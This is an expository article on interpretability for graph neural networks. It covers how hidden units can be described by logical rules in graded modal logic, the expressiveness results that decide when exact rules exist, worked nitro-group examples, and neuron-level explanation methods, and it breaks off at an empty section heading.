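# Logical Rules for Individual Hidden Predicates in Graph Neural Networks, and Their Grounding in Input Features

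## Graph neural networks, hidden units and logical rules

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects and the links between them. GNNs are used to predict the properties of molecules and to model social networks, road traffic and power grids. The network attaches a list of numbers to every object and revises that list several times, each time mixing in the numbers of the linked objects. Each position in the list is a hidden unit, also called a neuron or channel. Training determines what each unit responds to, without anyone specifying it in advance. Sometimes the response matches a property that a person can state, such as "this atom is a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours". A logical rule for a hidden unit is an attempt to state such a property precisely enough to check it.

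### Graphs and message passing

In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) defines an attributed graph as a set of nodes, a set of edges and a matrix with one row of features for each node. Nitromethane, CH₃NO₂, is a small example. Without its hydrogens, which some molecular datasets omit, it has four nodes: a carbon, a nitrogen and two oxygens. The nitrogen has an edge to each of the other three. Each node's features form a one-hot vector with one position per atom type, with a 1 at the atom's own type and 0 elsewhere. In the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, the carbon has (1, 0, 0), the nitrogen (0, 1, 0) and each oxygen (0, 0, 1).

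Almost all GNNs in use compute by message passing. Write h(v) for the current vector of node v. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, give the update in a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

h′(v) = UPD( h(v), AGG{ MSG(h(v), h(u)) : u is a neighbour of v } )

MSG turns each neighbour's vector into a message, AGG merges the messages into one vector, and UPD combines the result with the node's own vector. A layer updates every node once in this way. The starting vectors are the node attributes, and every later h(v) is a hidden vector. All nodes share the same three functions, and AGG ignores the order of its inputs, so the numbering of the atoms cannot affect the outcome.

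A common concrete version multiplies by weights, adds a constant and clips. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

h′(v) = σ( b + h(v)A + agg{h(u)}C )

where A and C are weight matrices, b is a bias vector, and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Take the sum as the aggregation and build a layer with two hidden units. Unit 1 has bias −2, weight 1 on "I am a nitrogen" and weight 1 on the number of oxygen neighbours. Unit 2 merely copies "I am an oxygen".

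| Atom | Own attributes | Sum over neighbours | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | max(0, −2 + 0 + 0) = 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | max(0, −2 + 1 + 2) = 1 | 0 |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | max(0, −2 + 0 + 0) = 0 | 1 |

The nitrogen's hidden vector is now (1, 0). Although the first coordinate looks like a detector for the nitro group, NO₂, it can also be 1 in a molecule without nitrogen. In dimethyl carbonate, for example, the central carbon has three oxygen neighbours, so unit 1 gives −2 + 0 + 3 = 1.

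A second layer takes these vectors as its input. Suppose one of its units has bias −1, weight 1 on the node's own unit 2, and weight 1 on the sum of unit 1 over the neighbours. Each oxygen gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The carbon gets −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the nitrogen gets −1, which ReLU clips to 0. In nitromethane, this unit is therefore positive only for the oxygens of the nitro group. It uses information from two steps away, since each oxygen's value depends on the other oxygen through the nitrogen.

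The part of the graph that can influence a node's vector in this way is its receptive field, which after L layers extends L edges from the node. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that an L-layer network of this kind gives the same output on a graph as on its unravelling, the tree formed by following every walk of up to L steps from the node and treating each walk as a separate branch. The unravelling has no cycles, so a three-layer network computes the same vector for the middle carbon of nonane, a straight chain of nine carbons, as for any carbon of cyclohexane, a ring of six (again leaving out the hydrogens and treating all bonds alike). A hidden unit in such a network therefore cannot test for a closed ring and can respond only to local features that happen to accompany rings in the data.

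### What aggregation and pooling keep

The choice of AGG determines which properties a unit can express. For the nitrogen above, whose neighbours are one carbon and two oxygens, the sum is (1, 0, 2), the mean is (1/3, 0, 2/3) and the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 0, 1). In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) worked out what information each aggregation loses. With one-hot inputs, the sum gives the number of neighbours of each type. The mean keeps only the proportions, so one oxygen out of two neighbours looks the same as two out of four. The maximum shows only which types occur, so no setting of the weights would let a first-layer unit tell one oxygen neighbour from two.

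Research on hidden units often uses two architectures. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), designed by Xu and colleagues, adds the neighbours' vectors to a multiple of the node's own and passes the sum through a small neural network. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the vectors of the node and its neighbours, usually with weights that depend on each node's degree (its number of neighbours).

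Many tasks ask for one answer per graph, for example whether a molecule is toxic. The network then merges the final hidden vectors of all the nodes into a single vector, a step called graph-level pooling or readout, and feeds that vector to a classifier. Sum and mean are again the usual choices. Unit 1 above is 1 at the nitrogen of nitromethane and 0 at the three other atoms, so sum pooling gives 1 and mean pooling gives 0.25. In a molecule of twenty atoms where the unit fires only at the nitrogen of a single nitro group, the sum is still 1 but the mean is 0.05.

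### The logic

A predicate is a property that is either true or false of a thing. "Is a nitrogen" is a predicate of nodes, written N(v) or just N, and O is the equivalent for oxygen. Simple predicates can be combined into longer formulas with conjunction (∧, "and"), disjunction (∨, "or", which allows both) and negation (¬, "not"). Describing graphs also requires the quantifiers ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). For example, ∃v N(v) is true of a molecule that contains a nitrogen.

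A more local quantifier is handier for single nodes. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau use graded modal logic, in which ◇≥k φ is true at a node when at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ. The nitrogen of a nitro group satisfies N ∧ ◇≥2 O. An oxygen of that group satisfies O ∧ ◇≥1 (N ∧ ◇≥2 O), which nests one quantifier inside another. This logic suits GNNs because a formula with L nested quantifiers, like an L-layer network, depends only on the L-step unravelling around the node.

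Unit 1 can now have an exact description. Its value is above zero when "is a nitrogen" (0 or 1) plus the number of oxygen neighbours comes to at least 3, and that happens precisely when

(N ∧ ◇≥2 O) ∨ ◇≥3 O

The second half of the formula accounts for the carbon in dimethyl carbonate. A hidden predicate is a yes-or-no property of a node, obtained by thresholding one or more hidden units. "Unit 1 is above zero" is an example, and the formula restates it in terms of atoms and bonds.

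The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "ands". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) defines a DNF as a disjunction of terms, where each term is a conjunction of literals about different variables. When the variables are true-or-false, a literal is a predicate or its negation. Here ◇≥2 O counts as a single true-or-false variable. DNF is useful for explanation because each term is a sufficient condition that a reader can check on its own.

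Most rule-extraction methods do not write DNFs directly. They fit a decision tree, a cascade of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and read the formula off the tree. Suppose the first question is "nitrogen?". On yes, the tree asks "at least two oxygen neighbours?"; on no, it asks "at least three?". In both cases yes leads to the answer 1 and no to the answer 0. Each path from the top to a 1 is a conjunction of the answers along it, and the tree as a whole is the disjunction of those paths:

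(N ∧ ◇≥2 O) ∨ (¬N ∧ ◇≥3 O)

This is true in the same cases as the formula for unit 1, but it has an extra ¬N only because the tree happens to test for nitrogen first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) removes such redundant conditions with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying Boolean formulas, and proves that the simplified DNF still agrees with the tree on every complete input. The paths that end in 0 give the exact complement, since every input follows exactly one path. For numerical inputs, each test checks whether coordinate k is at least t, and each such comparison becomes a predicate. Deeper trees give longer terms and usually more of them.

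### Explaining a prediction, a class or a unit

Most work on explaining GNNs concerns single predictions. A local explainer takes one input graph and marks the part that mattered for the output. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which scores the input's edges by importance. The edges that score above a cut-off form a subgraph. For one molecule that subgraph might be its nitro group, but the explanation doesn't extend to other molecules.

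Global explanations aim to describe the model's behaviour as a whole, usually one class at a time. XGNN, an early method, uses reinforcement learning to generate a graph that scores as high as possible for a given class. The user must then work out which features of the graph matter. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) argued that a single prototype cannot show how the network combines patterns, and produced Boolean formulas for each class instead. Geng and colleagues illustrate a class rule with "contains a nitro group ∧ contains a six-carbon ring ⇒ mutagenic". Researchers judge such rules by their fidelity (how often they agree with the network's output) and their coverage (how many of the relevant cases they capture).

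A rule for one hidden unit is global in that it should hold on every input graph, but it describes a component of the network rather than the network's prediction. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) say in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* that they were the first to study GNNs at this level. They matched the units of trained networks against formulas over base concepts, which are simple, readable properties such as "is carbon", "is next to two oxygens" or "has degree 3".

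Such rules can help check what a model has learned. In a network trained to recognise mutagenic molecules, Xuanyuan and colleagues found units that respond to NO₂, a known mutagenic group, and others that respond to carbon rings. The NO₂ finding is reassuring because toxicologists had independently established that group's role. But given the result on unravellings, a "carbon-ring detector" must actually detect something like carbons with the right neighbours, so the label would be wrong for molecules where such carbons sit in a long chain.

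Rules can also expose cues that nobody intended a network to use. In a network that sorts actors' collaboration graphs into action and romance films, one unit fires on nodes of degree at most 7 and counts strongly towards action, while another fires on those of degree at most 5 and counts strongly towards romance. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the network separates the genres by small differences in the size of film-making communities. This may work well on the dataset, but it is an odd basis for judging genre, and a user who expects the data to change would want to know about it. Azzolin and colleagues report that their class-level formulas also revealed some incorrect rules that a model had learned.

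The third motive is scientific discovery, since a unit might encode a regularity that chemists have not yet described. This is still mostly a hope, because the clearest chemical findings are rediscoveries, and Geng and colleagues list new links between structure and activity as future work. All three uses are also limited because several units can detect the same feature. Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three units in the mutagenicity network that act more or less as NO₂ detectors, so an accurate rule for one of them does not show how much the prediction depends on that unit.

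### The recurring datasets

Nearly every experiment uses the same few graph datasets. In each, the task is to assign a whole graph to one of two classes.

| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes and edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | atoms and bonds | mutagenic or not |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | atoms and bonds | mutagenic or not |
| BBBP | 2,050 | atoms and bonds | crosses the blood–brain barrier or not |
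| NCI1 | 4,110 | atoms and bonds | active against cancer cells or not |
| IMDB-Binary | 1,000 | actors, linked if they appeared together | action or romance |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 | users, linked if one replied to the other | question-and-answer or discussion |
| BA-2motifs | 800 or 1,000 | artificial | contains a "house" or a five-node cycle |
| BA-MultiShapes | 1,000 | artificial | contains exactly two of three shapes or not |

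The sizes of MUTAG and Reddit-Binary come from *Omni-Granular Ego-Semantic Propagation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022), and the others, apart from BA-2motifs, come from Geng and colleagues. The names are less reliable than the sizes, because papers sometimes use the same name for different datasets. *MotifExplainer* (2022) uses "MUTAG" for a set of 4,337 molecules, so a result "on MUTAG" may concern either collection. The "Reddit" dataset in Geng and colleagues' experiments contains 203,088 discussion threads and is not Reddit-Binary. They also describe each IMDB-Binary graph as one film, whereas *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the standard collection, describes networks built around individual actors.

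The two artificial sets add small shapes to Barabási–Albert graphs, which are random graphs in which new nodes attach preferentially to well-connected ones. BA-2motifs had 800 graphs when the PGExplainer paper introduced it, but *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version with 1,000, in which every node has the single attribute 1. IMDB-Binary has no node attributes. On such data a rule can only be about structure, and the choice of aggregation matters because a strict mean or maximum over identical attributes returns the same value at every node that has a neighbour, while a sum returns the degree.

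BA-MultiShapes is valuable because its true rule is known, which *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) calls a rare setting. The shapes are a house (H), a wheel (W) and a grid (G). By Azzolin and colleagues' definition, class 1 contains the graphs with exactly two of them, and a graph with all three belongs to class 0 along with those that have one or none. In disjunctive normal form class 1 is

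(H ∧ W ∧ ¬G) ∨ (H ∧ G ∧ ¬W) ∨ (W ∧ G ∧ ¬H)

Geng and colleagues state the rule without the negations. Taken literally, their version also covers graphs that contain all three shapes, so a method that recovers it may not reproduce the labels.

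## When a hidden unit amounts to a logical rule

Unlike BA-MultiShapes, whose rule was written before its graphs were made, a hidden unit has no rule written in advance. Before fitting a formula to the unit, a researcher has to turn its real-valued output at each node into a yes or a no, which gives the formula a target to match.

### Hidden predicates defined

Write h₁(v), …, h_d(v) for the values of the hidden units at node v after some chosen layer. The simplest hidden predicate picks one unit, k, and a threshold τ:

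P(v) is true when h_k(v) > τ

Several units together also give a predicate, for example "units 3, 8 and 21 all exceed their thresholds at v", as does any other Boolean combination of single-unit tests. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, and its predicate is a threshold on the weighted sum:

P(v) is true when w₁h₁(v) + … + w_d h_d(v) > τ

A single unit is the direction with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. Researchers usually learn other directions from data, for instance by training a small classifier on labelled nodes.

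Once the layer, the weights and the threshold are fixed, P is true or false at every node of every graph the network accepts, including graphs nobody has collected. An exact grounding rule must agree with P at all of these nodes. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) call this relation "capturing". A network captures a formula if the two agree at every node of every possible input graph.

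Xuanyuan and colleagues begin with a similarly strict definition. They call a neuron a concept detector if its thresholded value approximately matches some readable concept at every node of every graph. A concept is readable if a person who knows only its description can accurately predict where it holds on any graph. Since they consider near-perfect matches unrealistic in practice, they instead measure the average mismatch over the graphs in a dataset. That makes the definition usable, but a formula can match the neuron perfectly on the dataset and still be wrong about it on other graphs.

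### Clusters, importance scores and class rules

Some researchers look for concepts by clustering hidden vectors, for example with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. With two centres a and b, "nearer to a than to b" is a threshold along the direction a − b, so this cluster is a hidden predicate. With more centres, a cluster is a conjunction of such thresholds. Each node belongs to only one cluster, but it can satisfy many hidden predicates or none. Rerunning the algorithm with more data also moves the centres, while "unit 5 is above zero" keeps its meaning as long as the network's weights stay the same.

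An importance score measures how much an edge, node or unit affected an output. A predicate can hold at a node without affecting the output at all. Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons that detect a concept but contribute little to any prediction. In their IMDB-Binary network, some neurons that respond to high-degree nodes have positive weights towards both genres, so they are poor at distinguishing action from romance.

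The conclusion of a class rule is the network's label for a whole graph. Two networks could follow the same class rule and have quite different hidden predicates, since the final classifier can combine different units to reach the same labels.

Because most of the datasets label whole graphs, people often move from P(v) to its graph-level form, ∃v P(v), "some node satisfies P". Sum and mean pooling compute this form for a single ReLU unit with threshold 0, because ReLU values are never negative and so their sum or mean is positive exactly when at least one node has a positive value. Both can fail with a higher threshold. For example, ten nodes with the value 0.2 sum to 2, although none of them exceeds 1. They can also fail for a direction with weights of both signs, because positive values at some nodes can cancel negative values at others. Maximum pooling works for a single unit with any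 threshold τ, since the largest value exceeds τ exactly when some node's value does. It can still fail for a direction, because networks pool each unit separately and the maxima of two units can come from different nodes. To get the graph-level form of a direction's predicate, one has to compute the weighted sum at each node before taking the maximum.

The logical connectives also need care. The negation of the graph-level predicate "some atom is a nitro nitrogen" is "no atom is a nitro nitrogen", not "some atom is not a nitro nitrogen", which is true of practically every molecule, including nitro compounds. Similarly, a molecule can contain one atom that satisfies P and another that satisfies Q without containing an atom that satisfies both.

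### A unit with an exact rule

The following unit is a constructed example, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

h(v) = ReLU( 2·[v is nitrogen] + number of oxygen neighbours − 3 )

The bracket is 1 if v is a nitrogen and 0 otherwise. This unit gives nitrogen twice the weight it has in the nitromethane example, and its bias is lower by one, so the carbon of dimethyl carbonate no longer activates it.

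| Atom | Oxygen neighbours | Sum before ReLU | h(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen of a nitroso group | 1 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen of a nitro group | 2 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Nitrogen of a nitrate ester | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Carbon of a carbonate | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| Sulfur of a sulfate | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Phosphorus of a phosphate | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |

Take the hidden predicate h(v) > 0. It holds when 2·[v is nitrogen] plus the number of oxygen neighbours is more than 3, and since both are whole numbers, that means at least 4. If v is a nitrogen, two oxygen neighbours are enough. If v is anything else, it needs four. This gives

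(N ∧ ◇≥2 O) ∨ (¬N ∧ ◇≥4 O)

The ¬N is redundant, as it was in the decision tree's formula, so the exact rule is

(N ∧ ◇≥2 O) ∨ ◇≥4 O

or in words, "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours, or any atom with at least four". The derivation uses nothing but the weights, so the rule holds on every possible graph.

Changing the threshold changes the predicate. If τ is 1.5, the sum has to reach 5, and the rule becomes (N ∧ ◇≥3 O) ∨ ◇≥5 O. Among the atoms in the table, only the nitrate nitrogen satisfies it. The same unit can be roughly a nitro detector at one threshold and a nitrate detector at another, so a rule is incomplete without its threshold.

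### Two rules with identical scores

Someone who saw this unit fire on nitro compounds would probably label it "nitro group", N ∧ ◇≥2 O. Suppose the available molecules contain no phosphates, sulfates or other atoms with four oxygen neighbours. Then ◇≥4 O is false at every atom in the data, so the label and the exact rule have the same truth value at every atom. Any score that compares a formula with the unit on these molecules depends only on those truth values, so both formulas get the same perfect score. More molecules of the same kind would not distinguish them. A search that penalizes length would return the label instead of the exact rule, because the label is shorter.

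This could easily happen with MUTAG. Its molecules contain only carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and four halogens, so none of them has a phosphate or sulfate group. Xuanyuan and colleagues describe neuron 50 of their MUTAG network as an NO₂ detector. That description may well be right, but it would fit the MUTAG molecules equally well if the neuron worked like the constructed unit.

One remedy is to build the missing input. A MUTAG network has no input position for phosphorus, but tetramethyl orthocarbonate, in which one carbon is bonded to four oxygens, contains only atom types that the network can represent. The constructed unit gives 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 at the central carbon, so this one molecule refutes the label. However, the tester has to think of the right molecule. Here the tester can work it out from the weights, but that would rarely be possible for a unit in the third layer of a trained network.

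The error matters when someone applies the network to other kinds of molecules. DNA and ATP both contain multiple phosphate groups. If the unit counts towards a "mutagenic" prediction, so would each of these groups, and someone reading an explanation that mentions only nitro groups would not know this.

### Which networks match which logics

The constructed unit has an exact rule because its weights are convenient. In general, whether a hidden predicate has an exact rule depends on the network's architecture and the logic allowed for the rule.

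Barceló and colleagues showed first that every formula of graded modal logic has a message-passing network that captures it. Their construction gives each subformula a hidden unit of its own. Let clip(x) be x with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Then

- the unit for ◇≥2 O is clip(number of oxygen neighbours − 1);
- the unit for N ∧ ◇≥2 O is clip(unit for N + unit for ◇≥2 O − 1);
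- the unit for ¬N is clip(1 − unit for N).

After enough layers, each unit is 1 at the nodes where its subformula is true and 0 elsewhere. Every hidden unit in a network built this way amounts to a logical rule, but training does not follow this construction.

They also proved, conversely, that if a message-passing network captures a property definable in first-order logic, then graded modal logic can define it too. First-order logic is the standard logic of "there exists" and "for all", with quantifiers that range over nodes. The result holds for every choice of aggregation and update function because it follows from locality, meaning that each node receives information only from nearby nodes. For example, no such network can capture "there is an isolated node somewhere in the graph", since an isolated node has no edges to carry information to other nodes.

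The converse applies only to properties that first-order logic can define, and a sum network can compute others. For example, a unit with the value ReLU(number of oxygen neighbours − number of carbon neighbours) fires when a node has more oxygen than carbon neighbours. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that no first-order formula defines "more p-neighbours than q-neighbours". A given formula can count only up to some fixed number, so for large enough n it cannot separate a node with n oxygen and n carbon neighbours from one with n + 1 oxygen and n carbon neighbours.

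Richer logics can express the comparison because their formulas can compare counts with each other as well as with fixed numbers. Soeteman and colleagues recount that first-order logic with such counting and arithmetic can express every node property that a sum network with ReLU layers can, and some that the network cannot, such as "has an even number of neighbours". *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduces a modal logic, K#, whose formulas are inequalities between weighted counts. In K#, the constructed unit becomes 2·1_N + #O ≥ 4, where 1_N is 1 at a nitrogen and #O is the number of oxygen neighbours.

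The comparison of oxygen with carbon is beyond first-order logic only because a node may have any number of neighbours. In a molecule where no atom has more than four, "more oxygen than carbon neighbours" is the same as

(◇≥1 O ∧ ¬◇≥1 C) ∨ (◇≥2 O ∧ ¬◇≥2 C)

For a graph of users with up to 1,000 neighbours each, the same method takes 500 terms.

Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2026), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, turn this observation into a theorem. They call an aggregation k-bounded if it treats any vector that occurs more than k times as though it occurred exactly k times. With k = 1 it registers only which vectors occur, as the maximum does. A network with bounded aggregation can produce only finitely many different hidden vectors, and from this they derive exact matches in both directions, with no assumption that the property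 is first-order to begin with:

| What a layer aggregates | Only which vectors occur | Counts up to k |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | modal logic | graded modal logic |
| Neighbours and, separately, all nodes | modal logic with "somewhere in the graph" | graded modal logic with counting over the whole graph |
| Neighbours and, separately, non-neighbours | two-variable first-order logic | two-variable logic with counting |

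Modal logic here is graded modal logic with k limited to 1, so it can express "has an oxygen neighbour" but not "has two".

In molecules where no atom has more than four neighbours, no count exceeds 4, so capping the counts at 4 changes nothing. An ordinary sum network then behaves like a bounded one. The theorem allows any yes-or-no function of the final vector, including thresholds on single units, sets of units and directions. Every hidden predicate of such a network therefore has an exact rule in graded modal logic on these molecules.

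Averaging networks are weaker when the number of neighbours is unlimited. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) assumes continuous update functions and a final threshold, as in a hidden predicate on a ReLU unit. Among properties definable in monadic second-order logic (first-order logic plus quantifiers over sets of nodes), these networks can then express exactly those definable in alternation-free modal logic. A formula in that logic can use "some neighbour" or "all neighbours", but not both.

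Some networks also have a readout inside each layer, which aggregates the vectors of all nodes and passes the result back to every node. Unlike pooling at the end, this lets a hidden unit at one atom depend on atoms anywhere in the molecule. Barceló and colleagues proved that these networks capture every formula of two-variable logic with counting (C²). *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) illustrates what the counting quantifiers add with the statement "every node has at least d neighbours", which takes two variables in C² but at least d + 1 in plain first-order logic. In Barceló and colleagues' experiments on synthetic graphs labelled by C² formulas, networks without readouts struggled to fit even the training data, while those with readouts generalised to graphs of unseen sizes.

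They left open whether C² covers every first-order property that a readout network can capture. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C²*, proved that it does not. Their example on directed graphs is whether the edges form a strict linear order, like the results of a tournament in which every player beats everyone ranked below. Three layers suffice:

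1. A node with n incoming edges gets the number 10ⁿ. In an order of four nodes, the numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
2. Each node adds up the numbers of the nodes that point to it, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111.
3. The readout checks that no two nodes have the same number from the first layer, and that each node with 10ⁿ has a sum made of exactly n ones.

A linear order is definable in first-order logic but not in C². For undirected graphs, Hauke and Wałęga replace each arrow with a path of three edges whose coloured middle nodes mark the direction. A trained network is unlikely to compute powers of ten in this way. But the result means that a search limited to C² formulas may miss the exact rule for a readout network even when a first-order one exists.

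Node identifiers, such as coordinates in a geometric graph, also extend what a network can express. Soeteman and colleagues give the example of a maximum network that subtracts the smallest identifier among a node's neighbours from the largest. The difference is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbours, which the same network could not detect without identifiers.

### Exact rules that nobody can use

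The proof that an exact rule exists gives little idea of its length. The crudest way to obtain one is to list every neighbourhood, run the network on each and keep those where the predicate is true. Suppose there are 14 atom types, as in Mutagenicity, and at most four neighbours per atom. The neighbours form an unordered collection of up to four atoms, with repeats allowed, and there are

1 + 14 + 105 + 560 + 2,380 = 3,060

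such collections. The central atom can be any of the 14 types, which makes 14 × 3,060 = 42,840 one-hop neighbourhoods. Many of them are chemically impossible, but the network accepts them all.

The constructed unit fires on 133 of these. In 120 of them, the central atom is a nitrogen with two oxygens and up to two further neighbours. The other 13 have four oxygens around a central atom of another type, one for each of the 13 other atom types. The list of 133 cases and the two-term formula are both exact rules, but only the formula would be informative to a chemist.

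A second layer adds the neighbours' neighbours. Each neighbour can bond to up to three atoms besides the centre, so there are 14 × 680 = 9,520 possible branches. A centre of any type with up to four branches gives about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ neighbourhoods, even if cycles are left out. A third layer raises the number to about 10⁴⁹. Mutagenicity contains about 130,000 atoms, so it can include only a tiny fraction of the cases an exact rule has to cover.

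If the number of neighbours is unlimited, counting only up to k still keeps the number of cases finite, but that number grows even faster. The argument of Cuenca Grau and colleagues implies that a layer starting with s possible vectors can produce at most s·(k + 1)ˢ vectors. For 14 one-hot vectors and k = 4, this bound is about 85 billion, which becomes the exponent in the next layer's bound.

A hidden unit has a short formula only when its weights happen to allow one. Another constructed unit has bias −1 and weights of 0.9 for each oxygen neighbour, 0.4 for each nitrogen and 0.3 for each sulfur. It is above zero whenever its neighbours include any of these combinations: two oxygens; an oxygen and a nitrogen; an oxygen and a sulfur; three nitrogens; two nitrogens and a sulfur; a nitrogen and three sulfurs; or four sulfurs. With only three weights, the formula has seven terms, and they do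 not correspond to any chemical family. A trained unit may have a non-zero weight for every atom type, so its formula could be much longer.

Non-negative weights make it somewhat easier to express a hidden unit as a logical rule. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau study monotonic networks, in which adding neighbours or attributes can never turn a positive answer into a negative one. They prove that a finite list of minimal trees describes all the nodes that such a network accepts. The first constructed unit has two minimal trees: a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours, and an atom of unspecified type with four oxygen neighbours. The resulting formulas need no negation. However, the list can still be very long, and a trained network usually has negative weights too.

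Exact formulas are easy to write in K#, since 2·1_N + #O ≥ 4 just restates the weights in logical notation. For a unit with 28 non-zero weights, the formula would have 28 coefficients and be no easier to understand than the unit itself. Useful rules therefore have to be short and use properties that people recognise, and methods that search for a neuron's formula usually accept some errors to get such rules.

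### Single neurons or learned directions

A network can represent a property cleanly without giving it a unit of its own. If we add a second unit to the nitro example, g(v) = ReLU(number of oxygen neighbours − 3), it fires on any atom with at least four oxygen neighbours. For phosphorus in a phosphate, h and g are both 1, so h − g is 0. For the nitrogen of a nitro group, h − g is 1. Checking the remaining cases shows that h(v) − g(v) > 0 is true exactly when N ∧ ◇≥2 O is. Neither unit is a nitro detector, but the direction with weight 1 on h and −1 on g is, and a unit in the next layer can compute h − g using those weights.

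A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which passes messages through 16 layers on a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. They learned 4,096 directions, called features, from the eighth layer. At most 32 features can be active at any node because only the 32 largest values are kept, so whether a feature is active depends partly on the other features at that node. "Feature j is active" therefore means that the feature's value passes a threshold that varies from node to node.

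They then used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, to test how well a single feature or neuron could indicate tropical cyclones in a dataset where people had marked the storms by hand. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best neuron 0.01, which they call essentially random. That judgement is too harsh, because nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one. Flagging every node would score 0.0002, and a test that caught 90% of the cyclone nodes and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the others would score about 0.01. The feature is still far better than the neuron, but it is not close to an exact rule. If its precision and coverage were equal, it would miss about half of the cyclone nodes, and about half of the nodes it flagged would lie outside a cyclone.

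Intervening on the feature gives stronger evidence that it is part of the computation. MacMillan and Ouellette made GraphCast's predicted storms stronger by amplifying the feature and weaker by reducing it. Other features have less to do with weather, and some follow the model's mesh, in which only certain nodes have long-range connections. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and seasonal rhythms, so such rhythms can come from the weather data rather than from anything GraphCast learned.

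Neurons have the advantage that their predicates come from the network alone, whereas a feature also depends on the autoencoder's settings. The autoencoder also never reconstructs the hidden vectors perfectly, so when MacMillan and Ouellette edited a feature, they had to add the reconstruction error back so that GraphCast would otherwise work as before. In networks with ReLU, individual units also have a special status because ReLU clips each one separately. The GraphCast comparison is weaker evidence against ReLU units, since its "neurons" are coordinates of the node's embedding vector.

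In late 2026, opinion moved back towards interpreting language models through individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in one model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

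Even a direction with a clear meaning can be hard to turn into a rule over inputs. Two of the GraphCast features track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, but sea ice is not one of the model's input or output variables. A grounding rule for these features could not use "is covered by ice" as a base concept and would have to infer ice cover from the variables that GraphCast does receive.

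## Describing one neuron by searching over formulas

The usual way to find a short, approximate rule for a neuron is to choose a list of base concepts and search for the combination that best matches the neuron on a dataset. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this search for image and language models, and Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted it to graphs.

### Origins in image and language models

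Mu and Andreas started from Network Dissection, a method that gives each neuron of an image classifier a single label such as "water". They allowed formulas such as "(water or river) and not blue". Their test images came with annotations showing which pixels belong to each of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of pixel positions with the highest activations and compared this region with the region where a formula is true. Their measure was intersection over union, or overlap for short:

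overlap = positions in both regions ÷ positions in at least one region

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. The best single labels had a mean overlap of 0.059, and formulas with up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099. For one neuron, the label changed from "bullring" (overlap 0.05) to a list of sports fields (0.17). Even the improved values are low. If the two regions are equally large, an overlap of 0.099 means that each shares only 18% of its area with the other. After reading the formulas of 128 neurons, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

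The language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of its neurons fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", and it pushes the model towards "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly switch to "contradiction". When neurons with high overlap were active, the image classifier's predictions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), while the language model's tended to be less accurate (−0.60). A neuron that is easy to describe can therefore detect something useful or act as a bad shortcut.

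### The search on graphs

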